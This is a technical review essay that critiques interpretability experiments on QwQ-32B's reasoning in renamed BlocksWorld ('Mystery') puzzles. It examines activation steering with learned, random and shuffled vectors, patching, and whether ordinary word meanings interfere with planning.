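Copying an early state hardly changed the predictions. The researchers had chosen sentence pairs whose top predictions overlapped by less than 40%, so the 23% overlap after copying may be no higher than the overlap without it. The later layers presumably recomputed the word's sense from the surrounding words.

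This suggests that the early state at "attack" doesn't fix how the model later interprets the word. But both sentences in each pair contain the same word, so the copied state still represented that word, and we can infer little about what would happen if an intervention damaged the representation of the word itself. When Scott and colleagues set a whole early layer to zero, they destroyed essentially all of the difference between the two senses, so later layers still depend on the early representation even though they can revise it.

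Information about the word itself also persists after the model has taken context into account. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to recover the input token from each layer. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell towards the middle of the network, partly recovered, and fell again near the end. They also tested whether models represent a sentence as closer to its paraphrase or to a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. Shared words skewed the comparison at every depth, though less in later layers. So if the association of "attack" interferes with planning, the interference could occur well after layer 10.

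### Words on a grid

Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted their method from a simpler experiment. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a square grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words from a random walk on the grid, so each word was a neighbour of the one before. The prompt did not include the grid. The researchers averaged each word's hidden states over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages. With enough context, the plotted averages had roughly the same arrangement as the words on the grid.

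The same thing happened with a hexagonal grid and with a ring, for which the model saw random pairs of neighbours. The arrangement of the representations again depended on the layer. For one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides at layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

Language models tend to represent the days of the week as a circle in calendar order. In a further test, Park and colleagues shuffled the days into a new circle. At layer 21, the two directions of greatest variation still showed the calendar order, and the next two showed the new order. The model nevertheless learned to follow the new order in its predictions. This is a useful precedent for Mystery puzzles because a strong ordinary meaning remained in the hidden states while the model answered according to the new one.

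Park and colleagues tested whether the arrangement affects predictions by shifting the last word's hidden state along the main directions until it matched another word's position. On the ring, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new position 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the shift. On the square grid, the shift raised the rate from 17% to 57%. Using three directions instead of two raised the rates to 77% on the ring and 68% on the grid. The researchers describe the arrangement's causal role in predictions as real but incomplete.

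Researchers dispute how much of the model's ordinary performance depends on the arrangement. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a reply to Park and colleagues, points out that copying can solve the task. Induction circuits are groups of attention heads that predict B after A if B followed A earlier. In a random walk, B is always a valid neighbour of A, so this rule works without any map of the grid. Removing these heads substantially reduced performance.

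Park and colleagues rejected copying as an explanation because accuracy did not follow the curve that perfect copying after one or two sightings would produce. But a model that needs more sightings before it copies reliably would produce a different curve, so this doesn't rule out induction.

Copying can't fully explain every case. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), each point on a hidden grid could produce any of four words, and the researchers held back some possible transitions. The model still predicted them, although it could not have copied them. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues mixed walks from two competing graphs and found both structures in the hidden states at once. Patching late layers almost completely transferred the model's preference from one graph to the other. They conclude that the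 model copies and infers the structure in parallel.

### Having a representation and using it

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use such a map for anything besides continuing the walk. They call a representation *inert* in a given context if it can be read from the hidden states but plays no causal role in the response. They tested OLMo-2-13B and three sizes of Gemma 3 on square grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

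They used two measures to check that a map was present. The first, normalised Dirichlet energy, is low when neighbouring words have similar hidden states:

E = (sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over neighbouring words) ÷ (sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs).

The second measure is the correlation between distances in the hidden states and distances on the grid or line. As the context grew, energy generally fell and the correlation rose, so the models had formed maps of the grid or line.

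In the first experiment, the models had to give a valid next word. They usually succeeded when the walk appeared at the start of their own reply and they only had to continue it, but they struggled when it appeared in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The maps were about equally good in both conditions, so poorer representations don't explain the difference. One possible explanation is the induction rule, which works best when the next word is the next token.

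The second experiment used a task that the models couldn't solve by copying. After the walk, the prompt gave several examples of a rule, such as "move two steps down the grid", and then a new word to apply it to. On the 4-by-4 grid, accuracy reached about 40% for rules of one or two steps. For one-step rules, that is only slightly better than the 33% expected from randomly picking a word seen next to the given one. For two-step rules, it is well above chance, so the maps were of some use. The models did poorly on most other combinations of layout and rule.

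Models were typically much more accurate when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, and some exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid, so the rules themselves were not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues also found that the map was weaker at the words in the examples, where the model had to use it, than at the same words in the walk, and this was part of the problem. They tested reasoning models from 2025 too, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy was far lower on grids.

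Mystery puzzles are more favourable because the prompt states each action's rule outright, as the coordinate lists did, so QwQ-32B doesn't have to infer what "attack" does from examples. The recordings also come from the reasoning trace, where the model would use the representation if it ever does. The grid results therefore don't show that QwQ-32B's role vectors are inert, only that they could be inert even though they were found.

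Much smaller models provide a cleaner case because researchers know exactly which quantities the task requires. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. A classifier could recover how deeply nested each position was from the models' activations, but removing the directions that carried this information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about 1 point.

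Even here, it would be too strong to call the depth information "unused", because other interventions suggested that it helps direct attention, although the model does not need the directions that the classifier found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the general point that a successful classifier shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it to reach a decision.

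The same limit applies to the convergence in QwQ-32B. A closer observational test would compare solved and unsolved puzzles at the same point in the trace, but Kharlapenko and colleagues do not report this comparison. Clearer role vectors in the solved puzzles would suggest that the answers depend on them, but an easier puzzle, or a trace that had already found a useful approach, could produce both the clearer vectors and the correct answer. A changed representation is therefore not by itself evidence that the answers depend on it.

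## Adding vectors in early layers

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested whether QwQ-32B's answers depend on the role vectors that form as it reasons. They collected vectors from late in successful traces, added them near the start of other traces, and counted how many more puzzles the model solved. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length. In the early layers, the random vectors also raised accuracy. This side result is the main evidence from inside the model that the replacement words' ordinary meanings hurt accuracy.

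### The procedure

The researchers call the experiment positive steering. They ran it on fourteen namings, leaving out the random strings of naming 3. It has five steps:

1. Choose a layer. From 40 puzzles that the model solved, compute a vector for every action and predicate at that layer, 7,000 tokens into the trace. This is either the in-naming vector or the cross-naming vector. In the control condition, a list of random numbers takes its place, scaled to the length of the in-naming vector.
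2. Take 100 other four-block puzzles and keep the first 2,500 tokens of the trace that the model wrote for each one.
3. Between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, find every mention of an action or predicate.
4. At the chosen layer, mix the matching vector into the hidden states at those mentions.
5. Let the model continue from token 2,500 and check its final plan.

They repeated this at layers 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, steering one layer at a time. The mixing formula is

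h′ = s·h + (1 − s)·v, with s = 2/3.

They then multiply h′ by |h|/|h′| to restore the original length. They chose s = 2/3 after trying several values at layer 20 with learned vectors. A gentler setting, s = 4/5, did slightly better on average, but 2/3 had a more stable effect across namings. They do not report a separate search for the early layers or for random vectors.

The steered and unsteered runs share the same text up to token 2,500, so steering can affect the answer only when later tokens attend to the altered states. Mentions of "attack" in the prompt, in the first 1,500 tokens and after token 2,500 are not steered. Mystery traces average about 16,000 tokens, so the altered stretch is about a sixteenth of a trace. It also falls in the exploratory phase, before the model usually starts building chains of actions. If the ordinary meaning of "attack" harms the answer during that later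 planning, this experiment leaves the word's early-layer states at that point almost unchanged.

The software is numerically unstable over long traces, which could push accuracy either way. This is one reason the researchers used many namings. The software can also recompute stored states partway through a run, and the recomputed states lack the steering. Lost steering would make a real effect look smaller, so it can't explain a gain. A run with s = 1 would pass every state through the same code unchanged and measure the instability directly, but the published settings only range from about 0.5 to 0.9.

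### How far a hidden state turns

With s = 2/3, h′ is two-thirds of (h + v/2), and the rescaling discards the two-thirds. The intervention therefore adds half of v and restores the original length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates steering into a change of angle and a change of length, and here only the angle changes. If v is perpendicular to h, the state turns by

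θ = arctan(0.5·|v|/|h|).

In a space of 5,000 dimensions, roughly the size of QwQ-32B's hidden states, a random vector is typically almost perpendicular to any given state, with a cosine of about 0.014.

| Length of v relative to h | Turn at s = 2/3 | Turn at s = 4/5 | Original component left at s = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3° | 1° | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 6° | 3° | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 14° | 7° | 97% |
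| 1 | 27° | 14° | 89% |
| 2 | 45° | 27° | 71% |

Kharlapenko and colleagues do not report |v|/|h|, so the size of the disturbance is unknown. The in-naming vectors are probably shorter than the states themselves, because they are differences between states that have much in common. But such differences could give a ratio of 0.2 or a ratio of 1, and those would be very different experiments.

The ratio probably also varies with depth. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, notes that the typical length of a hidden state differs between layers and models, and so reports steering strength as the length of the added vector divided by the average length of an unsteered state. In the QwQ-32B experiment, that strength is 0.5·|v|/|h|. The same s could turn the hidden state a lot at layer 1 and only a little at layer 40, so differences in results between layers may partly reflect differences in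 steering strength.

The cross-naming vectors raise a similar problem because they are averages over namings. In early layers, where the words' own components dominate, averaging could leave them only about 27% as long as the in-naming vectors. If an in-naming vector turned a state by 27°, a cross-naming vector of that length would turn it by about 8°. The random vectors are as long as the in-naming vectors, so the cross-naming condition may have no random control of similar strength in these layers.

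### What happened in the early layers

At layers up to 10, random vectors raised accuracy above the unsteered baseline. Kharlapenko and colleagues plot the average change over the fourteen namings, with standard errors, but don't give the early-layer numbers. The plot's scale runs from −1 to 3 percentage points, so the average gain was at most about three more puzzles solved per hundred. Their table of significance tests starts at layer 20.

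They suggest that the random vectors disrupted the words' original associations and that this helped the model overcome "interference from misleading word meanings". They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, since the experiment was designed to test the learned vectors. The explanation may still be right, but the result supports it less than it would if they had predicted it.

Written out in full, the argument is:

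1. In early layers, the hidden states at the replacement words carry the words' ordinary associations.
2. Mixing in a random vector weakens those associations.
3. It changes nothing else that affects the answers.
4. Accuracy rises.
5. Therefore the associations were lowering accuracy.

### What a random control normally rules out

Researchers usually add random vectors to test whether any vector of the same length would have the same effect. Suppose adding a "flattery" vector makes a model flatter its users. If random vectors of equal length don't, the direction of the flattery vector must matter.

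Raj applied this test to seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each of 109 steering settings, he compared the learned vector with 20 random vectors of equal length. The learned vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 points, and the random ones had almost no effect. Raj concludes that this excludes "perturbation magnitude alone" as the cause. Because vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts, he also adjusted random vectors until they disturbed its answers to unrelated questions as much as the learned vector did. The adjusted vectors also had almost no effect on the target behaviours.

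Some researchers subtract the effect of a random vector from that of the learned vector. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five fixed random vectors for this, each matched in length to the steering vector, which also shows how much the result depends on the choice of random vector. In its basic condition, the standardised effect stayed between 4.84 and 5.06 across the five controls. Kharlapenko and colleagues do not say how many sets of random vectors they drew.

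From layer 20 onwards, the random vectors serve as an ordinary control. In the early layers, their effect is itself the evidence for interference, and the experiment has no separate control to show that this effect comes from word meanings. A suitable control would disturb the model as much as the random vectors do without changing the misleading associations.

### Do early states carry the associations?

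Probing work by Li and Subramani strongly supports the weaker claim that early hidden states identify the word. But a state can identify the word "attack" without representing violence or an opponent. The early layers may hold little more than the word's identity, with later layers adding most of its associations. In that case, steering at layer 1 can't disrupt the associations directly because they aren't there yet, but it could still prevent later layers from adding them by damaging the information that identifies the word.

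Interference may also peak deeper in the network. In paraphrase tests by Rizwan and colleagues, shared wording misled models most often at middle depths, where the words themselves were harder to recover. Wording therefore does not necessarily do the most harm at the depth where a word is easiest to identify. An early disturbance could still affect those later errors, since all later layers build on the early states.

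### Do random vectors weaken them?

The geometry gives a rough answer if the association of "attack" corresponds to a single direction u of length 1 in the hidden state. After steering, the component along u is

cos θ·(h·u) + sin θ·|h|·(v·u)/|v|.

The second term is tiny because a random vector has almost no overlap with any one direction. The first term is the original component multiplied by cos θ, so the association loses 0.5% of its strength if v is a fifth as long as h, and 11% if they are equally long.

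Everything else in the state shrinks by the same factor, including whatever label lets the model tell "attack" from "feast". Random vectors therefore dilute the association and the label equally. The interference explanation requires the model's plans to be more sensitive to a small loss of the association than to an equal loss of the label. This is possible because the later layers are nonlinear, but nobody has shown it for these puzzles.

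Other experiments show that small disturbances have little effect on a trained model's output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the hidden states after the first layer from one prompt's values to another's. The output hardly changed over long stretches, then changed sharply at a boundary. The boundaries became sharper with training and model size, and the regions between them seemed to correspond to differences in meaning. A small turn might therefore keep "attack" inside its region and leave its association intact. A turn large enough to cross a boundary might remove the association, but it might also make the model treat the word as a different one.

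The effect also depends on the direction in which the state is rotated. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotated states at layer 2 without changing their length, much as the QwQ-32B experiment does, and measured the response near the end of the network. The models were more sensitive to some directions than to others. A random vector may therefore have quite a different effect from a vector aimed at the word's association, even when both rotate the state by the same angle.

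Part of the effect of an early steering vector may also disappear before the puzzle roles emerge around layer 20. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked an injected steering vector through the layers that followed. The steered state became steadily more like the unsteered one, and the component along the injected direction decayed exponentially.

A much stronger disturbance would almost certainly do harm. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) describes a test in which researchers replaced the states of all earlier tokens with random vectors of the same length. On questions about capital cities, the models performed well only when the replacement came after about 20 to 25 layers. Before that depth, their answers still depended on the content of those states. If QwQ-32B really did improve with noise at layers 1 to 10, the noise probably left most of the content of its states intact.

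A manipulation check could settle whether the associations became weaker. Researchers could train a classifier on unsteered states to detect a feature of a word's ordinary meaning, such as whether it relates to conflict, then apply it to steered states a few layers above the intervention. They could also count how often the everyday sense of a replacement word comes up in the trace. Kharlapenko and colleagues report neither measurement, so the claim that random vectors weakened the associations rests on the rise in accuracy that the weakening is supposed to explain.

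### What else could have changed

The random vectors may have helped by making the puzzle's words easier to tell apart. The formula assigns one random vector to each action and predicate, so every steered mention of "plant" seems to receive the same vector, and every steered mention of "harvest" a different one.

Suppose the states for two related words have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the random vectors are as long as the states. Adding half of a different random vector to each state lowers the similarity to 0.9/1.25 = 0.72. Two mentions of the same word receive the same vector, so their similarity rises from 0.9 to 0.92. This makes the words easier to distinguish, even though each loses only about 11% of its association.

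This explanation is particularly hard to separate from interference because both predict the largest gains for coherent namings. Words from one domain resemble each other more, so they would benefit more from distinct tags. Drawing a new random vector for each mention would separate the two explanations, because it would dilute the associations just as much without providing a consistent tag.

Another possibility is that almost any disturbance helps on long, difficult problems. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) adds a few random vectors to a model's input, as if they were extra words. The vectors carry no learned content, and the tasks are ordinary mathematics and programming problems with no misleading vocabulary. On two programming tests, average accuracy rose by 2.1 to 6.2 points.

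The effect was larger on mathematics problems that the model had solved at most once in four attempts. With random vectors, 17.5% of new attempts succeeded, compared with 5.5% without them. The researchers think the random vectors change the first few tokens of the answer and lead the model to different lines of reasoning, after which the vectors' influence fades.

The vectors barely changed accuracy on most short-answer tests, and placing them before the question lowered one Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics from 85.8% to 76.3%. The 3.3-point gain on a set of competition problems amounts to one problem in thirty. Adding positions to the input also differs from altering existing words. Still, the results show that, with no misleading word to disrupt, noise can raise accuracy by more than early-layer steering did in QwQ-32B.

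QwQ-32B's decoding method makes this explanation more plausible. The researchers always took the most probable next token, so random sampling could not move an unsteered run out of a repetitive or unproductive passage. A small disturbance can change one token, which can then change everything after it. If some unsteered runs were stuck until they reached the 24,576-token limit, even arbitrary changes would get a few of them unstuck. Trace lengths for the steered runs would help test this, but the researchers do not report them.

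Models can also respond to the noise itself. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) disturbed the activations of a sentence and then asked models a two-choice question about the disturbance. The models could recognise it, so noise can give a model information as well as interfere with its processing. It is unknown whether noise made QwQ-32B reason differently, for example by checking its steps more often.

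### Runs that would separate the explanations

Several additional runs with the same random vectors would distinguish interference from a general benefit of noise.

| Run | If weaker associations are what helps | If any disturbance helps |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on other words in the same stretch of the trace | Little or no gain | A similar gain |
| Noise on the invented words of naming 20 | Little or no gain | A similar gain |
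| Noise on action words in ordinary BlocksWorld | No gain, perhaps a loss | A small gain, if there is room for one |
| Comparison of early-layer gains across namings | Larger gains for coherent namings | Gains depend on how many runs were failing |

Kharlapenko and colleagues report none of these. Naming 20 would be the most useful, because its words have almost no ordinary meanings to disrupt and the model's 29% accuracy leaves plenty of room for improvement. The researchers tested it and the four other namings they wrote later without steering, but did not test it with steering.

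Results on the ordinary puzzles would be harder to interpret. QwQ-32B already solves 96% of them, so accuracy could fall much further than it could rise. A fall would fit the interference explanation, since weakening the helpful meaning of "pick up" should lower accuracy, but it would also fit the view that noise harms a model that is already doing well. The traces average only 3,633 tokens, so the same stretch would come much later in the model's reasoning. Mentions of predicates are also much harder to identify in these traces.

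They report the learned vectors' gains separately for each naming, but only as the best result across layers 20, 30, 40 and 50, so we can't tell from those figures whether early noise helped the gardening words more than the mystical ones.

Even an early-layer breakdown could mislead if the namings start at different accuracies. Suppose noise corrects 3% of failing runs regardless of the words and harms none of the others. The gardening naming, which fails 95% of the time, would gain 2.9 points, and naming 2, which fails 53% of the time, would gain 1.6. The coherent gardening naming would improve more only because it has more failing runs. A fairer comparison would use namings with similar starting accuracy, such as the invented words at 29% and the cooking words at 27%.

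### When the learned vector strengthens the word

The learned vectors could also serve as a test, although Kharlapenko and colleagues do not use them this way. At layer 5, the model has barely started to represent the puzzle roles, so an in-naming vector from that layer is probably little more than the difference between one replacement word and the average of the four. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) fits this reading. Its index of how much word identity shapes hidden states is highest in the earliest layers of most models it covers, and starts above 0.9 in the two largest, Pythia-12B and LLaMA-2-13B.

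Suppose the hidden state at "attack" is m + w, where m is the part that all four action words share and w is specific to "attack". If the in-naming vector is roughly w, steering produces

m + w + 0.5w = m + 1.5w

before rescaling. The word-specific part becomes half as large again relative to the shared part. If that part carries the misleading association, in-naming steering in early layers should make interference worse, while random steering should reduce it.

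The reported results do not show such a contrast. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that in-naming steering improved performance, with a notable drop before layer 20. If it helped at the earliest layers too, both strengthening and diluting the word improved accuracy, which the interference explanation does not easily explain. Either a general benefit from disturbance or clearer labels would explain both results.

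This inference is based on how the vectors work, not on a measurement. The in-naming vector is an average over a word's tokens and the token before them, so it may not closely match the state at any one of those tokens. It could also strengthen both the label and the association, with a net benefit. Comparing the early in-naming vectors with the words' states in ordinary text would show how much of each vector simply represents the word.

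The researchers report that the cross-naming vectors had the greatest impact at every layer, and they interpret this as evidence that the vectors encode the abstract structure of the puzzle. That explanation is plausible in deeper layers, but the result is puzzling in the first few, where the vectors should contain little about the roles and should also be shorter than the random ones. If they did work best there, it may simply be because adding a shorter vector does less damage.

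### The case for interference

The best argument for the researchers' interpretation is that the steering result agrees with their naming data. QwQ-32B does worst with several sets of words that suggest rules of their own, such as words for gardening or for opening and closing. If those rules get in the way, disturbing the words' activations before the model has fully interpreted them should help, and it did. The two findings come from different methods, since renaming changes the prompt and steering changes the activations. A general benefit of noise would explain the steering result but not the differences between namings.

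That agreement is limited evidence because the naming data are ambiguous. Cooking words did fairly well despite their coherence, and related words may be hard because the model confuses them with one another. Clearer labels could explain both the naming data and the steering result.

The pattern across layers offers further support. Random vectors helped at layers up to 10 but slightly lowered average accuracy at layer 20, where the learned vectors helped. This would be expected if early states mostly represent words and later states represent roles, since noise would remove something harmful from the early states and something useful from the later ones. If noise helped only by sending the model down a different path, it is not obvious why its effect should depend on the layer. Shuffled vectors, discussed in the next section, also raised accuracy in the earliest layers.

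The effect of a general disturbance can also depend on depth. Noise added at layer 5 passes through 15 more layers than noise added at layer 20, so the model has more chances to dampen it or spread it to other tokens. The angle of the turn may also differ between the two layers, and we can't correct for that without knowing |v|/|h|. The layer pattern is therefore some evidence for interference, but much weaker evidence than it would be if the researchers had matched the angle at every layer.

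Invented words scored only about 4 points higher than the average of the same fourteen namings, which gives a rough and very uncertain estimate of how much interference lowers accuracy overall. If random vectors raised accuracy by 2 points, they would be removing half of that estimated loss by altering one layer at the words in a sixteenth of the trace. This could happen if early misunderstandings shape everything that follows, but it would be surprising if the vectors merely diluted each association by a few per cent.

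## Subtracting, shuffling and replacing vectors

Adding a vector can help a model even if the model doesn't rely on anything like it in normal use. To find out whether QwQ-32B depends on the role vectors it forms, Kharlapenko and colleagues also subtracted them, assigned them to the wrong actions and replaced hidden states with them.

### Enough to change the answer, or needed for it

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish two kinds of patching experiment. Copying a state from a successful run into a failed one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a state from a failed run into a successful one tests whether the state it replaces was necessary. Neither result implies the other. If either of two components can produce the answer, restoring one is enough, but breaking one has no effect. If the model needs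 both, breaking either one impairs the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't recover it.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that copying in a component's value from another run and deleting the component can affect the decision differently, using a simplified network whose decision is the sign of a sum. Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 in one run, for a total of −1, and +1 in another run, for a total of +2. Copying either component's value from the second run into the first gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the decision. Deleting either component instead gives −0.5, so neither is needed for the original decision. Copying changes the total by the difference between the component's two values, while deleting changes it by the value in the first run, and the size of one change doesn't limit the size of the other.

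Adding role vectors roughly tests whether they are sufficient, and subtracting them roughly tests whether they are necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that necessity is a claim about what would have happened without the vector. Evidence that adding a vector helps therefore can't establish that the vector is necessary.

Subtraction also needs a stricter control, because lowering a model's accuracy is much easier than raising it. Almost any strong enough disturbance will break some step in a long solution. A good control does as much general damage as the subtraction but leaves the role intact.

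### Subtracting the learned roles

Kharlapenko and colleagues call the subtraction negative steering. They took in-naming vectors from the point 4,000 tokens into the trace and subtracted each one from the hidden states at mentions of its word between tokens 2,000 and 4,000. They did this from layer 10 to layer 20 in one run and from layer 10 to layer 30 in another. In the control runs, they subtracted the same vectors after assigning them to the wrong words.

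Accuracy fell 2.3 ± 0.99 points further than under this shuffled control when the subtraction ended at layer 20, and 2.9 ± 1.06 points further when it ended at layer 30. If the difference is real, the model uses the role vectors, so they are not "inert", which is Lepori and colleagues' term for information that can be read from the hidden states but isn't used. It is harder to say how much the model needs them, because the paper gives only the gap between the two conditions and not how many puzzles the model still solved after the subtraction.

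The researchers used shuffled vectors because random ones were too weak a baseline. The rotation experiments in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* also showed that turning a state towards a direction for wealth or gender changed the later layers more than turning it by the same angle in a random direction.

Shuffled vectors have a different drawback. The four centred action vectors add up to zero, so if they are equally long, each has an average cosine of −1/3 with the other three. Subtracting the vector for stacking from "attack" therefore adds, on average, a third of the vector for picking up, which is the role "attack" should have. The experiment then compares removing the right role with slightly strengthening it, which could make the gap larger than it would be with a neutral control. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* uses a control that would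 avoid this problem. Its vectors are averages of the differences between randomly paired hidden states, so they have realistic statistics but no particular meaning.

The strength of the subtraction is also unclear, because the paper gives no coefficient. Subtracting one full vector at every layer from 10 to 20 would mean eleven subtractions, and their effects can accumulate. This could push "attack" well past having no role and towards the opposite of its role. The experiment would then test whether the model can be misled more than whether it needs the role to answer.

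### Removing the ordinary meaning

None of this directly tests whether the ordinary meaning of "attack" interferes. The researchers subtracted nothing below layer 10, and they were trying to remove the role the model had learned from the puzzle. At layers 10 to 20, the in-naming vectors probably still contain much of the word itself, so subtracting them would weaken the word's association, its usefulness as a label and its emerging role at once. Losing the association might have improved accuracy while losing the other two reduced it, and these effects can't be separated using only the net fall in accuracy.

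A direct test would steer layers 1 to 10 with vectors made from ordinary text. For "attack", the vector could be the average hidden state at several words for violence, such as "assault" and "ambush", minus the average at neutral verbs. Because the vector comes from several words, subtracting it should weaken the violent meaning but preserve most of what distinguishes "attack" from "feast". If the interference hypothesis is right, accuracy should rise, and it should rise less after subtracting an equally long vector for an irrelevant meaning, such as gardening. Kharlapenko and colleagues did not run this test.

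Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, came closer to it with a much simpler task. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", while the ordinary meaning favours "hospital". Wang measured the lead of the right answer,

S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital),

and compared it with the lead when a bland word such as "class" replaced "doctor". In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the lead was 16.8 with "class" and 8.0 with "doctor". The model still preferred the right answer, but the familiar word halved its lead on this scale. The average effect went in the same direction in all eleven models, so ordinary meanings do interfere in this task.

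Wang then patched hidden states from the bland prompt into the familiar one, using five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and definitions that reversed a word's meaning ("small" means "big"). Patching the defined word, its new meaning and the later mention together restored 92 to 106% of the lost lead. When the patched states came from a different item, the lead was smaller than without patching.

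The mismatched patches failed even though they suppressed the familiar answer at least as strongly as the matched ones did. They also suppressed the right answer, and by much more. In a Mystery puzzle, an early intervention might similarly remove the violent sense of "attack" but still lower accuracy, because it also damaged the link between "attack" and picking up. A fall in accuracy after a crude subtraction would therefore not rule out interference.

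In the early layers, Wang's method of replacing the states at the familiar word is almost the same as replacing the word in the prompt, so it adds little to what a renaming experiment would show.

### Giving each word the wrong vector

Kharlapenko and colleagues also repeated positive steering with shuffled vectors. In each naming, for example, every mention of "pick up" might receive the vector for "stack", and every mention of "stack" the vector for "put down". They steered the same tokens at the same strength as before, but covered fewer namings and layers. The effect on accuracy changed direction twice from earlier to later layers.

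| Layers | Effect of wrong-action vectors | The researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | Accuracy rises | The vectors disrupt the words' ordinary meanings |
| About 5 to 20 | Accuracy falls | They break the roles that are forming |
| 30 and above | Accuracy rises, about as much as with the right vectors | Action vectors share some structure, so even a wrong one can help |

The early gain agrees with the result for random vectors, but it fits one version of the interference hypothesis poorly. Early in-naming vectors probably capture little besides what distinguishes each word, so shuffled steering in the gardening naming would mix some of "harvest" into "plant" but leave everything the gardening words share unchanged. If the interference comes from a set of words that suggests its own rules, as the researchers propose, swapping one gardening word for another shouldn't reduce it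 much.

The early gain also counts against the idea that steering helps by making the words easier to tell apart. If the distinctive parts of the four words are equally long and equally far apart, adding half of another word's distinctive part to each shortens these parts by about 4%, which makes the words slightly more alike. Two other explanations of the gain avoid both difficulties. Disturbing the activations may help in general, or individual words may interfere and mixing them may weaken each one's meaning.

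The fall at about layers 5 to 20 shows that later layers use the information that was scrambled. That information isn't necessarily about roles, which separate clearly only around layers 20 to 30. At layer 10, the vectors may simply make "attack" look partly like "succumb", so the model confuses its labels.

The fall also does not show that the model needs the correct vectors at those layers. *Beyond Importance* (2026) tests components of a model by replacing their output either with zeros or with the output from another prompt. Wrong content can disrupt a component's task more than no content, so shuffling the vectors may do harm that removing them would not.

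The late gain is the result that fits worst with the claim that the vectors carry specific roles. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets out what such a claim requires. For example, a "Paris" vector should make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, a "Tokyo" vector should do the reverse, and random vectors should do neither. Giving "attack" the vector for stacking raised accuracy. By the paper's standard, it should have lowered accuracy, especially at layer 40, where the clusters for the four roles have settled.

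Shared structure doesn't fully explain the late gains, because centring has already removed what all four actions share. Stacking and unstacking could still share something that the other two actions lack, and the researchers found that the vectors for this pair were closer to each other than to the rest. Swapping those two vectors might do little harm, but swapping the vectors for stacking and picking up should do more. The late gains also varied between namings, so some may be chance.

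The best evidence that the vectors are specific to each action comes from around layer 20, where the right vectors helped and the wrong ones hurt. From layer 30 onwards, a gain from the right vectors is not by itself evidence that the roles helped.

### Replacing the states outright

In the experiment that Kharlapenko and colleagues call symbolic patching, a shared vector takes the place of each word's hidden state:

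r_symbolic(a) = r_mean + s·r̄(a).

Here r̄(a) is the cross-naming vector for action a, and r_mean is the average over all actions. This must be the average of the original states, since the centred vectors average to zero. The researchers replaced the states at action and predicate words between tokens 2,000 and 4,000 with the symbolic vectors, at every layer up to a chosen end layer. As a control, they assigned the symbolic vectors to the wrong words. Accuracy was consistently higher with the matched vectors than with the shuffled ones, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the model can work from an abstract role without the original name.

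They wanted the symbolic vectors to stay close to the model's normal states but set s to 10 and 20. With s = 1, the formula gives the average state plus the typical difference for one action. Suppose that difference is a tenth as long as the average state and perpendicular to it. The angle between the symbolic vector and the average state is then 6° with s = 1, 45° with s = 10 and 63° with s = 20.

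Some enlargement is reasonable because averaging over namings shrinks the vectors, perhaps to 27% of their in-naming length in early layers. An s of about 3.7 would make up for that, so even in those layers, s values of 10 and 20 would make the vectors 2.7 and 5.3 times too long.

States this unusual can affect a model in abnormal ways. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term *hidden pathways* for parts of a network that are inactive on normal inputs but become active during an intervention and affect the output. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models and showed that interventions could produce the expected answer through them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of using hidden pathways, but the figure was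 about 30% for one kind of optimised intervention in Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task. The matched and shuffled vectors in QwQ-32B are similarly far from normal, so distance alone can't explain why the matched ones did better. But that distance does make it less certain that the model was using them in its usual way.

The matched vectors may also contain some of the original word. The cross-naming average covers all the namings, so "attack" contributes one-fourteenth of the vector that later replaces it. Multiplying by 10 raises that contribution to about 70% of its original strength, and multiplying by 20 raises it to about 140%. The shuffled vector contains the same amount of the wrong word. Some of the matched vectors' advantage, particularly in early layers, could therefore come from the word rather than the abstract role. Computing each average without the naming it will replace would prevent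 this.

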